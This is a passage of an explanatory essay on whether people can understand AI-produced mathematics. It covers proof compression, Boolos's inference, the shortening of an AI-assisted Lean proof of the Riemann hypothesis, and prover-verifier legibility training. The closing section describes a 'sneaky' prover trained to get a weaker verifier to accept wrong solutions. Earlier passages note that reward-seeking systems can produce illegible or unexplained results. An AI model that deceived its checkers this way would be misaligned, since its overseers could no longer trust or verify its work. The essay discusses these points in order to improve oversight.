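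Yampolskiy adds several shorter arguments, which are less convincing. One uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He reasons that if explanations are like proofs, some correct decisions have no explanation. But a theorem that comes with a proof is not one of those statements. Another argument is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot fully understand a mind with many more. But a child can understand how a mechanical counter works, even one with enough digits to have more states than a brain, because each state follows from the last by the same rule. He also suggests that people could not understand a concept that requires an IQ above about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. IQ tests rank people against one another, though, so it is unclear what requiring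 such an IQ would mean.

### Strings that nobody can shorten

Yampolskiy uses data compression to argue that some decisions have no shorter account. He encodes each decision, along with the data and model behind it, as a whole number, and points out that no method can shorten every number without losing information. Kolmogorov complexity is the standard way to make this precise.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because even the shortest program has to contain more or less the whole record. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by no more than a fixed amount.

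Most strings, like the coin tosses, have no program much shorter than themselves, as we can prove by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by more than k bits can have at most n − k − 1 bits, and there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−k−1) = 2^(n−k) − 1 programs that short. Each prints at most one string, so together they print fewer than 1 in 2^k of the strings. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, fewer than one string in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself, whether the strings are a hundred bits long or a trillion.

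This limit applies to machines as much as to people. If a string has no shorter description, a superintelligent system can't find one either. Yampolskiy notes that one AI system would have the same trouble getting an explanation from another. An incompressible result would have no explanation for the system to share or withhold.

Proofs are also very unusual strings, because a short program can print a theorem's shortest proof, however long that proof is. For any theorem with a proof in Lean, a program could generate every possible proof in order of length, run Lean's kernel on each, and print the first one that the kernel accepts for this theorem. The program needs little more than the statement, the definitions behind it and a copy of the kernel. So if the shortest proof of some theorem were a billion lines long, its Kolmogorov complexity would still be tiny compared with its length. But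 the program would take absurdly long to run, and reading it would tell nobody why the theorem is true. As Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado, whom Yampolskiy quotes, point out, Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information a string contains, not how hard the string is to understand.

Technical designs can contain more detail that nobody can compress. A chip design might include a table of a million numbers that the system found by trial and error, with no rule that generates them. A reviewer could never learn why each number has its exact value, but might well understand why the chip needs a table, what range the numbers must stay in and what happens if one of them is slightly off. Unlike lossless compression, an explanation doesn't have to let the reader reconstruct the design.

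Yampolskiy considers one solution, which is to have the system deliver only decisions it has found to be compressible. He advises against it because the system would sometimes pass over the best decision, and doing so could itself be unsafe. How much is lost depends on the case. Engineers may do better to build a bridge they can understand, even if it is 2 per cent heavier than the best possible design.

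### Why useful results may be easier to shorten

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that the mathematics people discover and value is a tiny, unusually compressible part of everything that follows from the axioms. They start with the example of writing numbers. Writing 999,999 with only single strokes takes 999,999 strokes. With added symbols for ten, a hundred, a thousand, ten thousand and a hundred thousand, it takes only 54 symbols, nine of each new symbol plus nine strokes.

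This works because the strokes are interchangeable. In strings of letters, however, order matters, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the list of named pieces grows much more slowly than that number, some strings will shrink only by a constant factor. A formal proof is also a string in which order matters, so one might expect definitions to help little in mathematics.

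They tested this on Mathlib, Lean's community library, using a version with roughly 460,000 definitions, theorems and other entries. For each entry they counted the tokens in its Lean source, the layers of earlier definitions and theorems beneath it, and the basic symbols it would contain if someone replaced every name with what it stands for. The typical entry had about 50 to 120 tokens, whether it rested on ten layers or nearly 300, but the fully expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. One entry about vector bundles has 7 tokens and expands to about 10^48 symbols, and the longest expands to about 10^104. The numerals follow the same pattern, since each new symbol is short to define but stands for ten times as much as the last.

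These figures overstate how much a person has to learn, because the expansion repeats a definition every time something uses it, while a reader needs to learn it only once. The ratio of 10^48 symbols to 7 tokens is a fair measure of how much definitions shorten a statement for someone who already knows them.

It is harder to know whether the pattern will hold for results that machines find. People wrote Mathlib, and people tend to break long arguments into short pieces. *Post-human mathematics* (2013) describes human mathematics as a text made up of short definitions and theorems, and observes that human brains have limited memory and make mistakes. People also could never have found theorems whose proofs don't compress. So the study shows that human mathematics is compressible, but it provides little evidence about other mathematics worth having. The cap set with 512 members is limited evidence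 for the same reason. It takes 4,096 digits to write out and a short Python program can build it, but the search that found it only tried short programs.

One reason to expect machines' results to be compressible too is that machines also have to find them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI systems a billion times faster than people will have to stay on compressible paths, because they will be no better than people at handling proofs with a googol (10^100) steps. This argument rules out only the extreme cases, so it leaves a wide range of proofs that are too long for people but not for machines.

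Other evidence comes from proofs that AI systems have already written. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measured how much shorter formal proofs could be if they stated repeated passages once and reused them. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73 per cent of the possible saving and human research code 61 per cent. The possible saving is two to four times as large for AI-written proofs as for Mathlib's, and the collection of OpenAI proofs achieves a smaller share of it. So at least part of their length is avoidable. The gap narrows among proofs of similar size, and the measure only detects repetition, so it would miss a shortcut that needed a new idea. The Riemann hypothesis proof offers a bigger test, since a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems existed within a week.

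A theorem can be short to state and still have a long proof. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), Bengio and Malkin characterise valuable mathematics by short descriptions that lie close to many provable statements. The four colour theorem fits on one line, but after 50 years its proof still depends on a computer to work through cases.

### Short proofs that need a new concept

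The length of a proof also depends on which concepts it can use. In *Some more curious inferences*, Ketland (2005) considers 100 people who each live in exactly one of the 99 houses in a street. At least two of them must share a house, which people find obvious because there are more people than houses. Someone proving this without mentioning numbers, sets or functions would have to state that there is a person, another person different from the first, and so on up to 100, do the same for the houses, and then reach the conclusion by logic alone. Ketland estimates that this would probably take more than 100 million symbols.

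The philosopher George Boolos published a far more extreme example in 1987, in "A Curious Inference". It involves a function f of two positive whole numbers, which follows three rules:

- f(x, 1) = 2
- f(1, y + 1) = f(1, y) + 2
- f(x + 1, y + 1) = f(x, f(x + 1, y))

The function grows extremely fast, although its rules look simple. When the first number is 1, f doubles the second, so f(1, 4) is 8. When it is 2, f gives powers of two, so f(2, 4) is 16. When it is 3, f gives towers of powers, so f(3, 4) is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, which is 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. No physical quantity comes close to this number, and f(5, 5) is much larger.

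Boolos then adds two premises, which can be pictured with a row of dominoes. The first domino falls, and whenever a domino falls, so does the next. The conclusion is that domino number f(5, 5) falls. Anyone can see that it does, but a proof in first-order logic, which allows statements about all dominoes but not about all sets of dominoes, more or less has to go through them one at a time. According to Ketland, Boolos estimated that such a proof needs at least f(4, 4) symbols, which is more than a person or even a machine the size of the universe could write down.

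Second-order logic also allows statements about all sets of dominoes, and in it the proof takes about a page. A set is called inductive if it contains 1 and, for every number in it, also contains the next. N is the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. The proof has four steps.

1. If y is in N, so is f(1, y). This holds for y = 1, because f(1, 1) is 2, and each further step adds 2, which never leaves N.
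2. Suppose f(x, y) is in N for every y in N. Then the same is true for x + 1. It holds for y = 1, because f(x + 1, 1) is 2. And if f(x + 1, y) is in N, then f(x + 1, y + 1) is just f(x, something in N), which is in N by assumption.
3. So f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too.
4. The falling dominoes form an inductive set, so everything in N falls, including domino number f(5, 5).

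A person can follow this without any idea how large f(5, 5) is. Ketland later wrote the proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, using 14 short lemmas and one main definition, that of N.

*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains why clever lemmas are not enough in first-order logic. The lemma needed is about all properties, and first-order logic cannot express it. The obstacle is therefore a missing concept, and greater skill with the existing concepts cannot make up for it.

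An experiment with theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs, supports this. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to several provers that work in higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. None could solve it without help. When given two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for the claim that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set, several found a short proof, discovering and proving the necessary lemmas themselves. A single definition combining the two also worked and led to even faster proofs. The provers already had the necessary logic and speed, but people had to supply the concept. Repeating the experiment with a current language model would be a poor test, because its training data probably includes Boolos's paper.

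Kurt Gödel had noticed the general phenomenon, now called speed-up, in 1936. He compared systems of arithmetic that can talk about numbers, then sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there are infinitely many theorems of the weaker system whose shortest proof there is longer than f(n), where n is the length of their shortest proof in the next system up. For example, some theorems with a proof of length 1,000 in the stronger system need one longer than 10^1000 in the weaker. In a passage that Ketland quotes, Gödel added that moving up a level can shorten infinitely many existing proofs "by an extraordinary amount". He published no proof of the speed-up result. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Samuel Buss gave the first publicly known one in 1994.

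A related example shows that the saving comes from assuming the axioms are consistent. Consider the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than a googol symbols", where Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. If such a short proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it exists, which would disprove the statement and make the axioms contradictory. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the statement is true. Peano arithmetic can also prove the statement by checking every string of fewer than a googol symbols and showing that none is a proof of it, but this takes at least a googol symbols.

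The short argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Most mathematicians accept that assumption without hesitation. But a reviewer might one day have to choose between two proofs of the same result from an AI system. The first would be a page long and people could follow it, but it would depend on a new and much stronger axiom that they have little reason to trust. The second would use only Lean's standard three axioms, which they already accept, but it would be a billion lines long and only a kernel could check it.

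There is also no final system in which every theorem has a manageable proof. Suppose a program could use a statement's length to compute a limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do this. So whatever axioms and concepts people adopt, some short statements will have extremely long proofs, at least until someone adds a new axiom or concept.

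### Whether human minds have a fixed reach

People can learn the concept that is missing in Boolos's case. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher McGinn argued that some concepts might be beyond them altogether. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to an understanding of that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, and people can grasp things that a monkey can't, such as what an electron is. Human minds are biological products too, so it would be odd if they had no such limits. McGinn thinks consciousness exposes one of these limits, because some natural property of the brain explains it and people will never grasp that property.

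He adds that a mind may recognise a problem without being able to understand the solution, as children often do. For proofs, this would mean that people could state a theorem and have a kernel confirm it, but be unable to understand why it holds.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory with being unable to grasp it intuitively. The bafflement and spinning heads he describes are evidence about people's intuitions, not about what science can find out. Physicists calculate correctly with quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once, even if nobody can picture it.

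This seems right as a reply to McGinn, but it is less reassuring for a reviewer than for a scientist. People with a correct theory that nobody can grasp are close to the position they were in with Alpöge's 17 million lines. Vlerick and Boudry consider the sense of understanding irrelevant to scientific knowledge, partly because people have often had it about false theories, such as the idea that the sun goes round the earth. But for someone who wants understanding from mathematics, as Thurston did, being unable to grasp a correct theory is the problem. Vlerick and Boudry also warn against giving up early, quoting the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that a moving earth and deadly microbes once seemed just as contrary to common sense.

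In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He was partly replying to the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch says that if people lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He compares people to general-purpose computers, any of which can run any program given enough time and storage.

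Yampolskiy concedes almost the same thing. He writes that people will fail to understand some explanations in practice, even if they could succeed in theory with infinite time. So at least on this point, he and Deutsch disagree about what people can do with the time and memory they have.

**Working memory.** People can hold only about seven items in mind at once, whereas a machine could hold a trillion. But a concept can group many parts into one item. Someone who knows the definitions can hold that 7-token Mathlib entry in mind, along with the 10^48 symbols it stands for. The limit matters when a result has hundreds of parts that all affect one another and that no concept groups together. Writing the parts down stores them without combining them. One commenter in the same discussion objects that if a person relies on paper, any understanding would belong to the person and the pencil together.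 He says that with an unlimited notebook he could calculate a number like f(5, 5) but couldn't explain the result to himself.

**A human lifetime.** Someone who read one line a second for eight hours every day would cover about 420 million lines in 40 years, or nearly 25 proofs as long as Alpöge's. Learning concepts is much slower. If each took a week, someone who worked 50 weeks a year could learn 2,000 in 40 years, too few to understand a result that depended on 3,000. The same commenter says that as a small child he could not have followed an explanation of how group theory applies to semiconductors, but that in early high school he probably could have, with extra effort. The limit is therefore how much a person can learn in one life, and better teaching can raise it.

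**Shared expertise.** A hundred people reading at that speed could divide up Alpöge's proof and finish it in six days. None of them would know how the parts fit together, and each would have to trust the others about the rest. Mathematicians completed the classification of finite simple groups this way, and the method works if someone can grasp a summary of each part and see why the parts together prove the result. In Bassler's terms, which Secco and Pereira borrow, a group can make a proof locally surveyable just by adding members, but someone still has to survey it globally.

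On all three counts, Deutsch's claim holds up well for the individual steps of a proof. A person can check any step that Lean's kernel can, whereas a chimpanzee can't check a step of quantum theory. The claim is much weaker for whole results, and some versions defend it by broadening the meaning of "people". A review on Fourmilab counts computers, and perhaps eventually "our own intellectually transcendent" descendants, among the tools that make people universal explainers. But a descendant's understanding of a proof doesn't help the person who has to accept or reject it today. Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", which allows a defender to say that anything that stays mysterious wasn't worth understanding.

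Neither side has a decisive example. Another commenter on Deutsch observes that nobody can describe an idea that people are unable to think. Past successes don't show that people can understand everything, because they all involved ideas that people could think. Quantum theory, the usual example, doesn't settle the question either. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that physicists accept the theory because it works, not because it makes sense to them. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense if there are many universes, but the article says very few other physicists find that explanation compelling.

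### In principle, in practice, or for want of a concept

"Incomprehensible" can mean three things, and a reviewer who hears it about a result should ask which one applies.

A result is incomprehensible in principle if no person could follow any explanation of it, even with unlimited time and the best possible teaching. McGinn's cognitive closure would amount to this. A random string doesn't qualify, because it has no explanation for a machine to understand either. There is no agreed example of such a result. If one had a formal proof, a person could follow each step, so the part they couldn't understand would have to be the idea that connects the steps.

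Other results take too long to follow, even though people could understand every step and concept in them. Following the whole would take more than a lifetime, or require more people than could keep track of one another's work. Boolos's inference is an example for anyone restricted to first-order logic. So is a proof by a billion separate cases, if no idea covers many of them at once. More time, more people or better tools can help with some of these results, but for the rest a reviewer may have to settle for a certificate.

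When people can't follow a result, the most hopeful possibility is that they lack a concept, because one definition can reduce a proof that was too long to write out to a single page. Someone has to find that definition, and then people have to learn it, as strong chess players have learned ideas that researchers extracted from a chess program. The system that produced the result may already have the concept, or it may have found the result by brute force and have no shorter explanation.

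A reviewer who sees only a proof that nobody can follow will find it hard to tell whether a shorter one exists. Finding a shorter proof would settle the question, but years of failing to find one are very weak evidence that there is none. Establishing that would require ruling out every shorter candidate, which is feasible only for very small proofs. A system's claim that people could never understand its result is therefore almost impossible to check, and accepting it would excuse the system from explaining anything.

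## How the Riemann hypothesis proof was shortened and explained

Alpöge's proof was long mainly because nobody had yet tried to shorten it. Five days after he released it, colleagues at Anthropic published a version with less than a hundredth as much code. Explaining the proof has taken longer. By the start of December, several people had used AI systems to help write accounts of it, but nobody had independently reviewed a complete one.

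### Seventeen million lines and a joke

According to International Business Times, Alpöge said that he had pointed Claude to a line of attack that looked likely to work, and that some of the technical progress Claude then made relied on mathematics he had not mastered himself. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the resulting archive's files, puts its length at 17,374,215 lines. Two of the files contain the whole claim. One states four of the theorems, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. A reader who knows Lean can see within minutes what Alpöge proved, but understanding why it is true requires tracing chains of up to 203 files.

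The announcement also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. News outlets repeated the figure, which made the proof seem too long to read. On 23 November Alpöge explained on X that it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He had expected readers to guess this from the main theorem he quoted, a laboured statement that of two different real numbers one must be larger. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* gives a fuller account of the post. Any estimate based on the figure is worthless, including the calculation in IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* that the shortened proof would fill just under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

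The code really was long. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," Alpöge wrote in the same post. He released only the code because he did not want to attach a sloppy write-up to such a problem and did not think he could produce a readable one. He said he should have cleaned up the code first but had run into unexpected difficulties, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. When some people took this as an admission that the proof was flawed, he pointed out that it had passed its checks days earlier.

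### Deleting unused code

Volunteers had already started looking for the unnecessary parts. A GitHub project called rh-trim found that the final argument takes up 6.6 per cent of the proof, IT之家 reports. The rest builds the tools that the argument needs, including many established theories not yet in Mathlib. The project then automatically removed everything that the final theorems don't rely on. This cut the code by only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

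Deleting unused code does little to shorten a proof that takes a long route. Suppose someone proves that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by doing 99 additions. Each addition builds on the one before, so none can be deleted. The proof gets shorter only when someone replaces the additions with a different argument, such as that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Alpöge's archive seems to have been long for the same reason. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, every file except the final one is imported by at least one other file, so there were no unused files to delete.

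### Rewriting the proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted two new versions of the proof, which he had made with colleagues and Claude. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and the people mainly gave direction and advice. Sernau said he could not reveal much about the method, but he outlined it. He unrolled the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for parts to simplify, and rolled it back up into definitions.

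Unrolling helps because someone who reads one file at a time can miss a detour. Suppose one file converts temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and another, many files later, converts them back. Each conversion looks necessary in its own file, but the two obviously cancel when they are written out in full in the same place. Sernau said that working on the flat proof let him simplify across the boundaries between modules, as Lean users call the files.

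He presumably expanded names only down to some level, because some of Mathlib's entries would be too large for any computer to store if fully expanded.

Other parts needed completely new arguments. For example, Sernau says he entirely removed the part of the original connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about how numbers factor in certain number systems. He has disclosed so little that outsiders can't tell how much of the shortening came from cancelling detours and how much from new mathematics.

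Press reports slightly exaggerated the saving by comparing the lines of code in the new version with all the lines in the old one, including blank ones. IT之家 gives enough figures for a fair comparison, if its 14.7 million lines for the original include only code, as they seem to (Sernau spoke of about 15 million).

| Version | Lines of code | All lines, including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|
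| Original | about 14.7 million | 17.4 million |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | 477,000 |
| Compact edition | about 76,000 | 113,000 |

The original has about 193 times as many lines of code as the compact edition, and about 154 times as many lines in total. Comparing the original's total lines with only the compact edition's lines of code gives a ratio of 229. A person reading one line a second for eight hours every day would need 20 months to read the original and four days to read the compact edition.

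The compact edition may not be close to the shortest possible. An online commenter said he had rewritten about 70 per cent of the proof in 35,000 lines, using a single agent running an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. Nobody has checked his claim. At that rate the full proof would take about 50,000 lines, though the remaining 30 per cent might be the hardest part.

### Checking the shorter versions

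Someone who shortens a written argument can easily drop a condition that mattered. With a formal proof, anyone can run the kernel again after each change, and the statements of the five theorems stay the same throughout. Rubinstein compiled all 794 modules of the compact edition and found that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. It also passed Comparator with all six kernels, in a run that took five hours. His university's computers do not allow Comparator's sandbox, so he ran it without one, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on. Sutherland also checked the readable edition.

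The shorter proof also takes much less computing to check. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented server, according to IT之家. The new version takes one to two hours on a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. Many more people can therefore confirm the result themselves, even if they don't understand it any better.

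### Why the readable edition is longer

Sernau's team wrote the compact edition to use as few lines of code as possible. The readable edition is about four times as long, with a clearer structure, a navigation guide and a lot of documentation. About 224,000 of its 364,000 additional lines are code rather than comments.

A small theorem shows how code can grow as it becomes easier to follow. It holds that 2ab is never more than a² + b². This proof is short:

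```
theorem short_version (a b : ℝ) : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

`nlinarith` is a program that searches for proofs of inequalities, and the text in square brackets is a hint that the square of a − b is at least 0. A longer proof of the same theorem spells out how the hint helps:

```
theorem long_version (a b : ℝ) : 2*a*b ≤ a^2 + b^2 := by
  -- A square is never negative.
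  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  -- Multiply out the square.
  have e : (a - b)^2 = a^2 - 2*a*b + b^2 := by ring
  -- Substitute this into h, then move 2ab to the other side.
  rw [e] at h
  linarith
```

The kernel accepts both versions. A reader of the first has to work out why the hint is enough, which is quick here but would be exhausting over 76,000 lines. Much of the additional code in the readable edition probably writes out individual steps that the compact edition merges or leaves to a search program.

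Boolos's one-page proof was both shorter and clearer than the alternative because it introduced a new concept. Code can also get shorter by leaving more for the reader to work out. A system rewarded only for short proofs could therefore produce less and less readable ones, while the falling line count looked like progress. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) similarly says of the new editions that even a shortened computer proof differs from an argument written for mathematicians to study.

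### How the proof works

The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has made an illustrated atlas of the original proof, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He divides the argument into 14 components, links them to the Lean code and sums up the whole in three sentences. They are dense, but the outline needs only one formula, for a quantity that measures how regularly the primes occur up to some number y:

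G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over the whole numbers n up to y, and γ is again about 0.577. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For y = 10, only 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute, and their terms add up to 9.114. Subtracting 10 log 10, which is 23.026, and adding 15.772 gives G(10) as about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π, which is about 1.84. At y = 10 the permitted gap is about 0.15, and the actual one is about 0.02.

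If the zeta function had a zero off the line, G(y) would exceed this limit. Apart from the well-understood exceptions, the zeros are symmetrical about the line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would come with another whose real part is 0.6. Together with its mirror image across the real axis, that second zero would make G(y) swing up and down by amounts that grow like y^0.6. However small these swings were at first, they would eventually outgrow any multiple of √y.

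The proof rules out such zeros in three stages.

1. Number theory supplies a ceiling. For any small positive number ε, certain combinations of sums like G stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε) at every x in a range from Y to Y^(3/2), such as from 10,000 to 1 million. There are ranges like this arbitrarily far out.
2. Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the line would push the sums through the ceiling. With ε = 0.01, for example, the ceiling grows like x^0.59, more slowly than the swings from a zero with real part 0.6. Making ε smaller deals with zeros closer to the line.
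3. Since the zeros are symmetrical, there are none to the left of the line either.

The first stage contains nearly all the difficulty. Naskręcki reports separate kernel checks of the other two stages, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. A mathematician who follows those two stages therefore knows that the only claim left to the machine is that the ceiling holds.

Rubinstein has written a 15-step guide to some of the ideas behind the first stage, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of the main ideas is to construct objects that are divisible by high powers of primes but cannot be very large. Number theorists have long used a simple version of this. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, and this number is divisible by 11, 13, 17 and 19, the primes between 10 and 20. Their product, 46,189, therefore can't be more than 184,756. In general,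 the number of ways to choose n things from 2n is less than 4^n, so mathematicians can limit how many primes there are between n and 2n without finding them.

The new proof needs a far more precise limit, which it gets from far more complicated objects that come from elliptic curves and theta functions. Naskręcki describes chains of about √x constructions called theta lifts, so a chain for x = 1 million would contain about a thousand of them. The simple example explains why divisibility can limit the primes, but not why these particular objects achieve the exponent 1/2.

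### Written accounts and who has read them

Rubinstein is also writing a much longer account for the zeta function alone, in the style of classical number theory. He uses Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini to help him study the proof. The first version, which appeared on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which he proves using published theorems, and from an inequality he calls (M), which has much the same role as Naskręcki's ceiling. He has not proved (M) but has reduced it to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which he proves outright.

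The Lean proof has no such assumptions, so these gaps are only in the explanation, but they fall in the hardest part of the proof. The draft still helps with that part. Rubinstein states the hypotheses in classical terms, so specialists can examine them one at a time without knowing Lean. He fully works through the simplest case, which comes from the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve. He also lists the published results that the Lean code uses and records what remains to be written up.

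Some other accounts aim to cover everything. The rh-lean-roadmap project has published 1,687 pages, and Naskręcki has prepared a 1,155-page version. Root.cz reports that readers can follow the mathematical arguments in both step by step and connect them to the verified code, but that AI systems wrote much of the text and no full independent review by people had taken place. *The Riemann Handbook*, by the GitHub user tamnd, explains a Lean proof in tamnd's own repository. No kernel has checked any of this prose, so, like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, it may not match the Lean proof it describes.

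Some maps of the code rely only on a machine's reading of it. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a classifier assigns each file to a field of mathematics, but its choice matches a language model's reading of the same file only about half the time. The page also marks the steps of Alpöge's timeline on the map, using a blueprint whose author matched the steps to names in the code by searching it and reading parts of it. Its maker says this is one reader's interpretation.

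No mathematician had read even the shortened proof from beginning to end when Sernau published it, and he supplied no paper with it. The Fields medallist James Maynard said he was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but noted that no human yet fully understood the solution. The number of people who have checked the theorem with a computer is growing quickly, but as far as anyone has reported, nobody can yet defend the whole argument without one.

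*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), posted on the day of the announcement, lists three new results from most to least "digested". Alpöge is an author of all three, which relied heavily on AI and have Lean proofs.

- The first concerns the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that a solution can break down in finite time, and they wrote a proof that people can read.
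- The second is a similar result by Alpöge and Buckmaster for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. People can technically read the paper, and the strategy is broadly clear: find an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. It still needs a proper, professionally written proof.
- The third is the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, for which there was only Lean code. Even the strategy was something that people would have to extract from it.

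Tao ordered the proofs by how much work people have left to do, not by how certain the proofs are, because a kernel can accept the third as readily as the first. Since then, the Riemann proof has moved somewhat closer to the position of the Navier–Stokes result, now that specialists can read an outline of its strategy. Tao expected people to need some time to digest the proof, but noted that they at least had a human author to talk to. That author, Alpöge, is still learning parts of the proof himself, so he can help less than usual, but he can explain what he was trying to do and why.

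On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to Dedekind zeta functions, which do for certain larger number systems what the zeta function does for the whole numbers. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles, but the code relies on three additional axioms. Each is meant to state a published theorem, and someone still has to confirm that they all do. If they do, the method will have produced a new result before anyone could fully explain the original proof.

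Alpöge thinks that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be simple, and that many truly difficult steps would suggest a gap in current human mathematics. In the 1940s, André Weil proved a counterpart of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. In that setting, the zeros come from an object called H¹, whose structure explains their position. In his post of 23 November, Alpöge pointed out that nobody has yet found the corresponding object for ordinary numbers. If he is right, a short explanation requires a concept that people don't yet have, and cutting lines of code or translating them into prose is unlikely to supply it.

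## Training systems to write for weaker readers, and teaching the readers

Sernau's team directed the shortening of the Riemann proof by hand, which would be hard to repeat for every result if a system produced hundreds a week. One alternative is to train the system to write for less capable readers, and another is to teach people the concepts it uses. Both are meant to bridge the capability gap, the difference in ability between the system that produces a result and whoever checks it.

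### A game between a writer and a checker

A solution is legible if a less capable reader can tell its correct steps from its incorrect ones. Training a model only to get answers right can make its solutions less legible. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an OpenAI experiment that trained a model this way on school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it started solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, they were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

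Their remedy adapts the prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. The prover is a large language model that writes solutions, and the verifier is a much smaller one that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover should get the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. Every training problem has a known answer, so an ordinary program can check whether a solution ends with the right one.

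1. The prover writes many solutions, and the program marks each one as correct or incorrect using the answer key.
2. The verifier learns from these marked solutions to score correct ones above incorrect ones.
3. The prover practises both roles on a separate set of problems. Its reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the answer's correctness fits the role.
4. The prover's new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, join the training data for the next round. Both models then start again from their original state, so only the data changes between rounds.

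The reward that worked best compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions in the helpful role and the verifier scores them 5, 3, 1 and −1, for an average of 2. The first is 3 above average, so it earns 3 points if it is correct and loses 3 if it is wrong. The second is 1 above average, so it gains or loses 1 point in the same way. The last two are below average and lose 1 point each, even if they are correct. In the sneaky role, the gains and losses for the top two are reversed, so the most convincing solution earns 3 points if it is wrong and loses 3 if it is correct.

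Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for every solution that didn't fit its role, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise sneaky solutions by their style rather than by their errors.

In the ideal outcome, the helpful prover writes only correct solutions, and the verifier accepts all of them (completeness) and rejects every incorrect solution that any prover could write (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that this outcome is equivalent to an equilibrium of the game if the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover can write anything. Real neural networks only approximate this ideal, and nobody can test a verifier against every possible deception.

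### How well people judged the solutions

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

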